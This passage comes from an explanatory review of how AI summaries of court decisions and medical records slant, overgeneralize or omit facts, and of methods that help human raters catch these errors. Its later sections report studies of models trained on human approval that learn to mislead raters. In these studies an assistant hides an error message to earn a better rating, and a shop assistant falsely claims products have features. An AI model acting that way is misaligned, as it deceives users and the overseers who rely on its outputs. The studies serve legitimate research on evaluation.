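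Summarizers may shift emphasis without being told to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four small or older models summarized news interviews and product reviews. Another model labeled the tone of each text as positive, negative or neutral, and the label changed between source and summary in about 22% of cases. In about 6%, the summary resembled the first third of the source clearly more than the middle third. These rates are rough because no people rated the summaries. In the interviews, the label changed from negative to neutral in 9–13% of cases and from neutral to negative in 7–9%, a pattern that an inconsistent labeler could also produce.

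### Summaries written for one side

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had language models summarize court decisions for readers with opposing interests. They randomly selected 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law, which includes lease disputes. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each wrote four summaries of every decision, 1,600 in all. One summary was for a judge and one was for no particular reader. The other two were for the prosecutor and the defense lawyer in criminal cases, and for each party's lawyer in private-law cases.

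The prosecutor's prompt instructed the model to consider facts for and against the accused, as Swiss law requires of prosecutors. The defense prompt instructed it to provide arguments that would help a client in a similar position, facts to support them, and replies to likely objections. The defense summaries were therefore meant to be one-sided. Cho and colleagues worry that such summaries could look balanced to readers, and that future assistants might infer a user's role from past conversations and slant summaries without being asked.

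In one case, Switzerland had deported a man and later convicted him of staying illegally, announcing the conviction only in an official gazette. He missed the deadline to challenge it. The court acknowledged that the authorities could have advised him to leave an address, but held that he should still have expected a ruling and arranged to hear of it. Llama's defense summary included the same two facts but reversed their weight, arguing that his failure to leave an address did not change the fact that the authorities could have advised him to. It also concluded that he deserved a new deadline without mentioning that the court had refused him one, which is an omission rather than a shift in emphasis.

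### How much the selection shifted

To measure selection, the researchers had language models list the legally relevant facts in each decision and label each one as favorable, unfavorable or neutral to the defense. In private cases, the labels concerned the party that had appealed. The models then checked which facts each summary included. The researchers did the same for legal reasoning, meaning the parties' arguments and the court's interpretation and application of the law. The favorability score is a simple difference:

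favorability = share of favorable items included − share of unfavorable items included

A summary that includes 60% of the favorable facts and 50% of the unfavorable ones scores 0.10. The table gives average scores for criminal cases, with GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 as the evaluating models. The last row is for summaries that legal experts wrote for a Swiss law blog.

| Summary written for | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
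|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense lawyer | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| No one in particular | 0.047 | 0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Readers of the law blog | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.037 | −0.062 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the models systematically selected content to suit the reader's role, but the selection of facts barely changed. Defense and prosecution summaries differed by only one or two percentage points on facts, and summaries written for no particular reader favored the defense more than the defense summaries did. The selection of reasoning changed more, by about seven points. In private cases, the two sides' summaries differed by about two points on facts and in no consistent direction on reasoning.

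The score may understate the slant because it records only whether a fact appears, not whether the summary presents it as decisive. In the deportation case, Llama's summary would get the same credit as a balanced summary for including both the man's failure to leave an address and the authorities' failure to advise him.

### What legally trained readers noticed

Three people with formal Swiss legal training checked the summaries for a sample of ten decisions, five in criminal law and five in private law. For each decision, they had the full text and nine summaries, one from the blog and four from each model. They scored how well each summary covered the facts and reasoning, and said whether it seemed particularly favorable to the defense or to the party that had appealed.

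In criminal cases, the annotators judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The pattern was less clear in private cases. The annotators' agreement on favorability, corrected for chance, was 0.47 in criminal cases and 0.28 in private ones. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, two annotators would have agreed on about 74% of criminal summaries and 64% of private ones, compared with 50% by chance. They may have disagreed partly because the question was ambiguous, since even a balanced summary of a case that the defendant won could seem favorable to the defense.

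The results show that legally trained readers can recognize an openly partisan summary when they have the decision and are asked about favorability. But the defense summaries were so easy to recognize that an annotator could have answered correctly without reading the decision. The published example from o1 refers throughout to "our client" and opens with a list of arguments in the client's favor. In criminal cases, o1's defense summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 425 for its prosecution summaries.

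The human judgments in Cho and colleagues' study match the automated scores only in direction, although the paper says the judgments mirror the scores. The annotators' judgments of o1's defense and prosecution summaries differed by more than 80 percentage points, while the automated scores differed by one to seven points. The annotators probably responded more to the summaries' wording than to which facts they included.

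The check also covered only five criminal decisions, so a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. It included no summaries that the researchers had slanted while keeping a neutral tone, so it cannot show how often lawyers would miss a less obvious slant. The annotators did not choose between summaries, so we don't know whether they would have preferred the balanced ones.

### Research findings stated too broadly

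Summaries of medical research can mislead in a similar way by making a finding sound more general than it is. One study found that weekly injections of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This distorts the finding by broadening its scope, but no single word contradicts the source. That makes it harder to spot than the San Diego tool's error of calling a heart valve problem "moderate" when the cardiologist had called it severe.

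Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries in which ten models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts looked for three kinds of broad claims in the conclusions: statements about a whole category without a number or qualifier ("parental warmth is protective"), results in the present tense, and recommendations. They counted a summary as overgeneralizing if it made such a claim and the original did not. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who had written each one, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

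The table shows how often six of the models overgeneralized when summarizing the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad claim, so the highest possible rate was 80%.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
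| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Experts had also summarized the 100 full articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. Their summaries made broad claims about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in summaries by three of the models as in the experts'. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, for example, this odds ratio would mean that 76% of the three models' summaries did, which is less than twice the share. Peters and Chin-Yee note that other human writers, such as university press officers, might overgeneralize more than these experts.

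Many of the overgeneralizations were slight. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in a sentence about coffee counts as one, although it would mislead few readers. Recommendations missing from the original could do more harm, but they appeared in at most 5% of the older models' summaries of all 200 abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee say their results challenge the Stanford study, in which physicians often judged models' summaries more complete and correct than experts'. The Stanford physicians judged summaries of clinical texts, so both results could be right. But the physicians were asked which summary contained less false information, and a rater might not count a missing qualification as false. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect, but did not test, that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training, which would teach models to overgeneralize.

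### How readers respond to slanted wording

Readers notice the difference between broad and cautious wording, but they don't necessarily trust the cautious version more. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated one-sentence research findings on five-point scales. Each finding appeared in a broad form ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Averaged with 100 responses from two chatbots, the ratings for how widely a finding applied were 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for the broad form, and 0.30 lower for hedged wording. Credibility ratings hardly changed, rising by 0.05 for the past tense and falling by 0.14 for hedges. A summary that accurately keeps the source's "might" could therefore seem slightly less credible than one that drops it. The participants had not seen the studies,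 so they could not tell which wording was justified.

Slanted wording can change what readers believe about a treatment. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 900 people, mostly patients, to read either a news story that exaggerated a treatment's benefits or a version rewritten without the exaggeration. Those who read the exaggerated story rated the treatment's chance of helping patients 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on a ten-point scale. Some of this difference may come from warnings the researchers added to the rewritten stories, such as one that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval.

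Experts can sense a problem and still be swayed. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review, describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without such exaggeration. The exaggeration led them to rate the research 0.59 points lower for rigor but the treatment 0.71 points higher for benefit, and made them more interested in reading the full article.

### Choosing between a balanced and a slanted summary

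No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between a balanced and a slanted summary of the same source. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) came close. Six people read 50 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, listed the opinions in them, then rated the fairness of summaries made up of 15 of the tweets. Most called the lopsided summaries "very unfair" and the evenly split ones "very fair". But they judged one summary at a time, and listing the opinions beforehand had prepared them to notice when some were missing.

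*Differential Bias* (Palomino, Potthast and colleagues, 2022) did use pairs. Crowdworkers read two texts of four short arguments each and said which was more biased, or whether they were equally biased. Without help, they were right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Even when one text was entirely one-sided and the other evenly split, only about half answered correctly. Accuracy rose to 64% when workers first labeled each argument as for or against. A separate group that had received an explanation and passed a test reached 58% without labels, though the test may have selected better workers.

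These workers knew to look for bias and could find it without reading a source. A rater comparing summaries of a court decision usually has neither advantage. Other studies asked people which of two news articles is more biased (*Newsalyze*, 2021, and *Enhancing Media Literacy*, 2024) or how politically slanted two chatbots' answers are (Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). None of them used summaries of a shared source.

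The missing experiment would start with a panel of lawyers or physicians, who would list the important points in each source and rank them before seeing any summary. Researchers would then write a balanced summary that follows the ranking, and slanted versions with the same facts, length and quality of prose. Only the order of the facts and the prominence given to each would change. For a court decision, one version would lean toward each party, so that raters' sympathies could not explain the result. For Mrs. K.'s discharge note, a pair might look like this:

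> **Balanced:** Mrs. K.'s kidney function fell, and she must stay off lisinopril until a blood test next week. A lung spot, probably a scar, needs a repeat scan in six weeks. Her pneumonia improved on antibiotics.

> **Slanted:** Mrs. K. came in with pneumonia, which improved on antibiotics. Other: kidney function fell, no lisinopril until a blood test next week; lung spot, probably a scar, repeat scan in six weeks.

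Both have 35 words and report the same findings and instructions, but a busy doctor could easily stop reading the second one too soon.

Researchers would randomly assign raters to work with or without the source. Some pairs would contain two balanced summaries, to show how often raters choose by style or chance. Raters would first choose the better summary overall, before any mention of slant could alert them to it. They would then say what they concluded from each summary, such as how strong the losing party's case was or what the patient's doctor should do first. Next they would report any faults, and finally they would say which summary was more slanted.

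If raters reported the slant but still chose the slanted summary, they would have noticed the problem and given it little weight. If they reported nothing but drew different conclusions from the two summaries, the slant would have misled them without their noticing. If only raters who had the source preferred the balanced summary, that would suggest they had used the source. To reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60% choosing the balanced summary, the experiment would need about 390 independent choices in each group, spread over many sources.

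## Helping raters see errors: marked spans, fact lists and machine critiques

A defender of pairwise comparison could argue that these failures come from the question raters are asked. Raters who only have to say which summary is better have little reason to look for errors and nowhere to record them. Comparing summaries might even help them notice what one leaves out. The experiment by Palomino and colleagues gives this view some support, since crowdworkers were much better at picking out the more biased text when they labeled the arguments first.

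Researchers have tried adding to the comparison task by having raters mark errors, check each summary against a list of facts, or read criticisms written by an AI model.

### Marking errors while comparing

The most direct test of marking errors comes from translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge translations of news articles under three sets of instructions. In the first, they saw a single translation and marked each error, its type and whether it was major or minor. In the second, they saw two translations of the same passage side by side and marked the errors in both. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, or that they were about the same. The same three people judged each translation under all three sets of instructions, so differences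 between raters can't explain the results.

| Measure | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which is better, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on which is better, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
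| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Agreement here is corrected for chance. "Shared errors" are errors in wording that appears in both translations. The percentages show how often a translator who marked such an error in at least one translation marked it in both.

Marking errors side by side raised agreement, though only slightly for Chinese to English. It also seems to have drawn attention to serious errors in that pair. The translators marked fewer errors in total (9,779 compared with 13,275), but the number of major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Part of the increase came from translators reclassifying errors of style or terminology. But in a sample of 50 passages, the researchers also found many accuracy errors that the translators had not marked at all when they saw one translation at a time. In English to German, the number of major accuracy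 errors barely changed.

The gain in consistency matters for training. When both summaries contain the same error, a rater can't record it by choosing between them but can by marking it in each. Translators who worked on one text at a time usually failed to mark a shared error in both texts.

But about half of that gain may have another cause, because consistency also rose by 18 to 20 percentage points between translations that the translators had never seen side by side. They marked single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards in general, but another year of practice or a second look at the same texts could have had the same effect. Consistency is also different from detection, since an error that a translator overlooks in both texts doesn't enter the calculation.

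The bare question worked well for ranking translation systems. Its results matched those of the other two methods in nine of ten system pairs, and the difference in the tenth was not significant. It also took about a third as long as marking errors side by side. A developer who only wants to know which system is better overall may reasonably skip the marking.

### Why summaries are harder to mark than translations

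A translation is supposed to contain everything in its source, so a rater can compare the two phrase by phrase and count any gap as an error. A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so the rater has to decide which gaps matter. The passages in the translation study were also short, averaging 32 English words in one language pair and 72 in the other. In both pairs, side-by-side raters agreed most on the shortest passages.

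A rater also can't mark an omission in the summary, because there are no words to mark. The rater could mark the missing fact in the source instead, but would have to search for it there. The error counts that Song and colleagues report include only errors marked in the translations, so they don't show whether comparison helped translators notice missing content.

Marking fabrications and distortions should carry over better, but people disagree about where these errors are. In the hotel study, *Real-World Summarization*, two people's markings overlapped by only 0.20 or 0.34, depending on the measure, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o's markings overlapped even less with those of one of the two people (0.09 or 0.19), so having a model mark the passages would not have settled which errors were real.

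### Facts missing from both summaries

A list of facts gives raters something definite to look for. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) built a prototype that provides such lists for depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. The prototype's nine transcripts average about 3,760 lines.

A language model first extracts the key facts from a transcript, each with its page and line numbers. It then labels each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in each summary. The lawyer sees the two summaries side by side, with green marking facts in both, blue marking facts only in summary A and yellow marking facts only in summary B. The program also lists facts missing from both. Clicking a fact's citation opens the testimony that supports it.

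Two short summaries of Mrs. K.'s discharge note show why that last group is useful:

> **Summary A:** Mrs. K.'s pneumonia improved on antibiotics. A small spot on her left lung, probably a scar, needs a repeat scan in six weeks.

> **Summary B:** Mrs. K.'s pneumonia improved on antibiotics. Her kidney function fell on day 2, possibly from dehydration.

| Fact in the note | Summary A | Summary B | Group |
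|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia improved on antibiotics | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Lung spot needs a repeat scan | Yes | No | Only in A |
| Kidney function fell on day 2 | No | Yes | Only in B |
| No lisinopril before next week's blood test | No | No | Missing from both |
| Went home on day 5 | No | No | Missing from both |

A careful physician might choose A because someone has to arrange the scan. That would be sensible, but a developer would learn nothing about lisinopril from either choice. Comparing the summaries wouldn't expose the omission, because neither mentions the drug. With the fact list, the physician can see the omission before choosing.

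The list also includes the day Mrs. K. went home, which hardly matters. For a transcript of several thousand lines, hundreds of facts could be missing from both summaries, and the lawyer would still have to pick out the important ones. Farzi and colleagues hope to let users label facts as vital.

A more serious weakness is that a model writes the list. If it misses the lisinopril instruction, the screen will show no gap, and the physician may trust the summaries more than they would have without a list. A model similar to the summarizer may also miss similar facts. Suppose the list leaves out a tenth of the important facts. It will reveal 90% of the summarizer's omissions if the two sets of missing facts are unrelated, but only 50% if it leaves out half of the facts that the summarizer omits.

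Farzi and colleagues present the prototype as a demonstration and report no trial with lawyers, so its benefits are untested. Displays that look helpful can disappoint, as Gooding and colleagues initially found when they tested a word-highlighting tool.

### A fixed checklist for court cases

Experts can instead decide in advance what every summary of a certain kind should cover. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) evaluated summaries of US civil rights lawsuits with an existing expert-designed checklist of 26 items. The items include the filing date, the parties, the remedy each side wants, court rulings, appeals, the terms of any settlement and the findings of any court-appointed monitor. A rater who works through the list will look for settlement terms even if neither summary mentions a settlement.

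This helps most with rare items. Settlement terms appeared in only eight of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the documents, and models often left them out. The best of the 12 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but no more than 0.12 on its three weakest items, all about settlements. Omissions also increased with case length. Gemini's summaries contained 64% of the checklist details in the experts' summaries for the shortest cases and 48% for the longest, which ran to roughly 380,000 words. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may omit less.

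Gemini's summaries included 55% of the details in the experts' summaries, while 67% of Gemini's own details matched the experts'. Dou and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that the models omitted more than they hallucinated. The figures are good evidence of omissions, at least by the experts' standards, but they don't show how often the models invented facts, because an unmatched detail may be a true one that the expert left out.

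No fixed list covers everything. Dou and colleagues found facts outside the checklist in 78% of the expert summaries, with an average of 6.8 per summary. Many may be minor, but a rater who relied on the checklist alone would not notice if any were missing. A checklist for discharge notes would surely include medication changes and pending tests, so it would cover both instructions in Mrs. K.'s note. It would be less useful for a patient whose most important problem was unusual.

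The checklist made some judgments consistent. When three trained undergraduates recorded the checklist details in the same ten summaries, their lists scored an average of 83.6 out of 100 for agreement. Each corrected a list that OpenAI's GPT-5 had extracted, which probably made their lists more alike. They also read only the summaries, so the score does not measure how well people would find the same details in hundreds of pages of court documents.

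### Checklists for medical consultations

*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) used a separate fact list for each consultation. For each one, a clinician listened to the recording, wrote down every fact discussed and marked it as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Three other clinicians used these lists to judge 20 AI-written notes. They marked each statement in the note as correct or incorrect and each fact on the list as present or absent.

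The table shows their agreement, corrected for chance, on how many errors each note contained. The last column comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which clinicians worked from the recording without a list.

| Errors counted | With a checklist | With the recording only |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Incorrect statements | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The two studies used different notes and different numbers of raters, so Savkov and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Raters can also agree on how many facts are missing but disagree about which ones. Agreement on individual facts was lower, at 0.74, but still good.

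A shared list helps raters agree partly because it makes them overlook the same things, such as a drug allergy that both the list and the note leave out. The researchers checked the lists by having raters listen to the recordings afterwards, and the raters changed only 3.9% of their verdicts, mostly from incorrect to correct. But the raters reconsidered only the statements in the notes, so this check could not uncover a fact missing from both the list and the note.

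A pilot study provides better evidence about gaps in the lists. Two clinicians independently wrote lists for the same ten mock consultations. Clinician B's lists contained 94% of clinician A's facts, but A's contained only 78% of B's. The figures were almost the same for critical facts, so A left out about a fifth of what B considered critical. Some of those facts may not have been important, since the clinicians sometimes rated the same fact differently. The two clinicians' lists together would miss about 1% of the facts by the proofreading formula described earlier, but the true share would be higher if both clinicians tended to overlook the same facts.

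Agreement on importance, at 0.52, stayed much lower than agreement on presence. Clinicians can use a checklist to establish that a fact is missing but may still disagree about whether its absence counts as an omission in the sense used here.

The method is expensive. Writing a list for a ten-minute consultation took about an hour and produced 56 items on average. Judging two notes took another 35 minutes, not counting the time spent listening to the recording afterwards. The clinicians were paid £70 an hour, so the first pair of notes would cost about £110 to judge and each further pair from the same consultation about £41. Researchers testing a few summarizers could afford this, but a developer who wanted tens of thousands of comparisons probably could not. A list for a long hospital stay would also take far longer to write.

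### Criticisms written by a model

Having a model point out possible errors is much cheaper. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using a model trained to criticize summaries. Labelers read a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a short summary of one aspect of it, then listed every flaw they could find. Some labelers also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

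Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers inserted a flaw meant to be hard to detect, recorded it, and later checked whether the labelers had found it, so the results include a detection rate.

| Measure | Without criticisms | With criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
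| Model-written summaries in which labelers reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The criticisms clearly helped, although labelers who saw them still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Reports of missing information increased the most. The work took hardly any longer. Labelers also made more invalid reports, up from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary, because they reported more flaws overall and about the same share were valid.

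In the simple model described earlier, this much help could change which summary wins. If 70% of raters who miss a flaw prefer the flawed summary, raising the detection rate from 27% to 45% would increase the sound summary's share of choices from 49% to 62%.

However, those labelers were searching for flaws, not choosing between summaries. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving labelers criticisms during comparisons, with weaker results. They took the majority choice of five unassisted labelers as correct and measured how often an assisted labeler matched it. Criticisms written by people significantly improved the match rate, while the model's criticisms improved it by a small amount that could have been due to chance.

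That standard may have hidden some of the benefit. If most of the five had overlooked a flaw, a labeler who caught it with the model's help would have been marked wrong. The comparison experiment therefore can't show how much criticisms help with errors that most raters miss, which are the ones they need help with.

The model was also much weaker than current ones, and it was trained on flaws that labelers in the same pool had written down. It could point out flaws that some of them already recognized, but its training data included few that all of them overlooked.

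### How well models notice omissions

A model can help with omissions only if it detects them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes that each had one planted error. In 293 notes they removed a fact that was in the consultation transcript, and in 202 they added or altered something. They then asked a model to judge each note and its error-free version against the transcript, using eight set-ups.

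The model scored the flawed note below the sound one 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. Asking explicitly about completeness made the model flag more notes but hardly improved its ability to tell incomplete notes from complete ones. In one set-up, it flagged 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones.

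Fox and colleagues argue that a model asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing to check. Performance improved when they had the model list the facts in the transcript and then decide whether each one was in the note. A version that used a single long prompt caught 36.9% of the omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% and falsely flagged 2.7%. Both did poorly when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, although a reader might not notice the omission either.

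About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest came from having to give a verdict on each one. If people respond the same way, showing raters a list beside two summaries, as in the deposition prototype, will help less than requiring them to mark every fact as present or absent, as Savkov and colleagues did.

These results probably understate what the best current models can do. All eight set-ups used the same OpenAI model with step-by-step reasoning turned off to limit cost and delay. A Google model that could reason caught about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, even without a list of facts. Fox also works for Composo, which evaluates AI systems, and the team developed the method that checks each fact separately.

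Fox and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, are no worse at catching omissions than other errors. They cite the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but that experiment had too few errors to support the comparison.

Some developers produce training data using automated tools that check whether the source supports each claim in a summary. These tools cannot find omissions because they only check claims that the summary contains.

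### When the model's warnings are wrong

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many wrong warnings if most summaries are sound. Suppose one summary in ten has an important omission. If a model flags 36.9% of those and 6.2% of the rest, about 60% of its warnings would be wrong, compared with about half for the more cautious method. Raters would have to check every warning against the source, and those who trusted the model would mark down good summaries, as some workers did when they saw GPT-4's suggestions in the short-story study by Subbiah and colleagues.

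In a newer study, *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed a model's warnings about hospital summaries. The researchers trained a model on thousands of past hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. For a new patient, a second model checks an AI-written summary against the 100 highest-ranked sentences and flags any that the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions. Checking a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

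Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten warnings for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reviewed ten warnings per summary from a system that used a general-purpose model to judge importance.

| Warnings | OmitEHR | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |

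In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one of OmitEHR's warnings, so nearly every summary lacked something that two physicians considered important. But they often disagreed, and their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.43, assuming each confirmed the same number of warnings. As with the consultation checklists, deciding whether a missing fact mattered was the difficult part.

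Training a model on past summaries takes little extra work because clinicians have already written them, but the model also learns the clinicians' habits. If they routinely leave out a certain kind of instruction, the model will tend to rank it as unimportant.

The clinicians did not search the full notes, which ran to about 580 sentences per patient, for omissions that the program had missed, so the confirmed share is not a detection rate. No clinicians reviewed the same summaries without help, so the study also can't show how many of the confirmed omissions they would have found on their own.

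The clinicians may also have confirmed some warnings because the short explanation a language model supplied with each one made it look plausible, even though the explanations were not supposed to address whether the fact belonged in the summary. They did not accept everything, since two-thirds of the general-purpose model's warnings were confirmed by neither clinician. But Lin and colleagues included no deliberately false warnings, such as one about a fact already in the summary, so they could not measure how often the clinicians would accept a mistake.

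No published experiment appears to have planted real omissions and false warnings in pairs of summaries and then asked physicians or lawyers to choose between the summaries. Such an experiment would compare raters who work alone, raters who see only correct warnings, and raters who see a realistic mixture of correct and false warnings. If raters with the mixture chose the complete summary less often than those working alone, the warnings would do more harm than good, even if they helped raters find more omissions.

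## Training clinical summarizers on preferences about factual support

Developers can also use automated warnings to choose which of two summaries a summarizer learns from, without showing the warnings to raters. Two research teams did this for hospital summaries in 2026, and both reduced false statements. It is less clear whether their summarizers left out more information.

### How a choice changes the summarizer

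Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only a source x, a chosen summary y⁺ and a rejected summary y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the penalized reward that Stiennon and colleagues used. If r is the reward and π₀ is the summarizer before training, the summarizer that maximizes the penalized reward writes summary y with probability

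π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both summaries of a source, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can calculate without a reward model:

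loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen summary has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Multiplying their difference by β gives a score difference, which σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts into the probability that the chosen summary is preferred. Before training, both logarithms are zero, so this probability is 50%. Training then makes the chosen summary more likely and the rejected one less likely, and pairs that the summarizer still ranks wrongly have the largest effect.

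The rater only decides which text is y⁺. If the chosen summary of Mrs. K.'s note calls the lung spot "a scar" and the rater doesn't notice, training makes the whole summary more likely, including the distortion. If both summaries contain the same distortion, the two effects roughly cancel. An unnoticed error ends up in a rejected summary only by chance, so training doesn't consistently discourage it over many pairs. If both summaries leave out the lisinopril instruction, nothing in the formula refers to it.

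Training can also turn a modest majority preference among raters into a near-certain choice by the summarizer. In the simple model described earlier, when only a tenth of raters noticed the missing warning, the flawed summary won 63% of choices, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.53. If the summarizer was equally likely to write either summary before training, and β is 0.05, the value used in one of the clinical studies below, the formula's ideal summarizer would write the flawed one about 40,000 times as often as the complete one. Real training moves toward this ideal but stops well short of it.

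### Approval without correctness

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. The analysis assumes that raters fill in the rest from their beliefs. Training then maximizes how good the result looks to the raters, which may differ from how good it is. In one example, an assistant hides the error message from a failed installation and gets a better rating, because the user takes the absence of an error message as a good sign. Someone who rates summaries without reading the source closely is in a similar position. If they assume that a summary would mention any important drug warning, they won't lower their rating when one is left out.

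The best-known experiment on this problem used questions and programming tasks instead of summaries. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had a few minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points in three set-ups but barely changed how often the models were right. People also approved wrong outputs more often after training. Some models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

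In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge the experiment. They examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading questions never received the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. Because it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

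*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* repeats only one of the three set-ups, without the human evaluations, and accepts that training on approval can in principle reward misleading people. It includes a reply in which members of Wen's team say they withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The original result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. But its flaw resembles a real problem with summaries. Even if a developer gives a reward model the full record, it may still learn from the choices of people who, like many of the crowdworkers in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, hardly used the source.

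*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar effect in a simulated shop, using assistants trained for immediate user satisfaction. Users could see only a product's price and had to ask about its features. Before training, a small Llama model claimed that a product had the requested feature in 21% of cases where it had no information about that feature, and in 12% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing. After training, it did so in 85% and 68% of those cases. The model's probability estimates suggested that it had not become confused about the facts. The paper also reports an increase in true but misleading statements, which in a summary would be misplaced emphasis. These users could not check the answers, whereas a physician with the record can check a summary, at least in principle.

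### Letting a claim checker choose

One way to avoid raters' blind spots is to choose the preferred summaries without raters. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) present VERI-DPO, which builds training pairs from automated checks of individual claims. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

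The checker, or verifier, is another small model, trained on claims that clinicians had labeled. For each claim in a summary, a search program finds related passages in the patient's notes. The verifier then labels the claim "Supported" if the notes establish it, "Not Supported" if they contradict it, and "Not Addressed" if they do neither. Many fabrications, such as an appointment that nobody made, would therefore count as "Not Addressed". Below, "contradicted" replaces "Not Supported".

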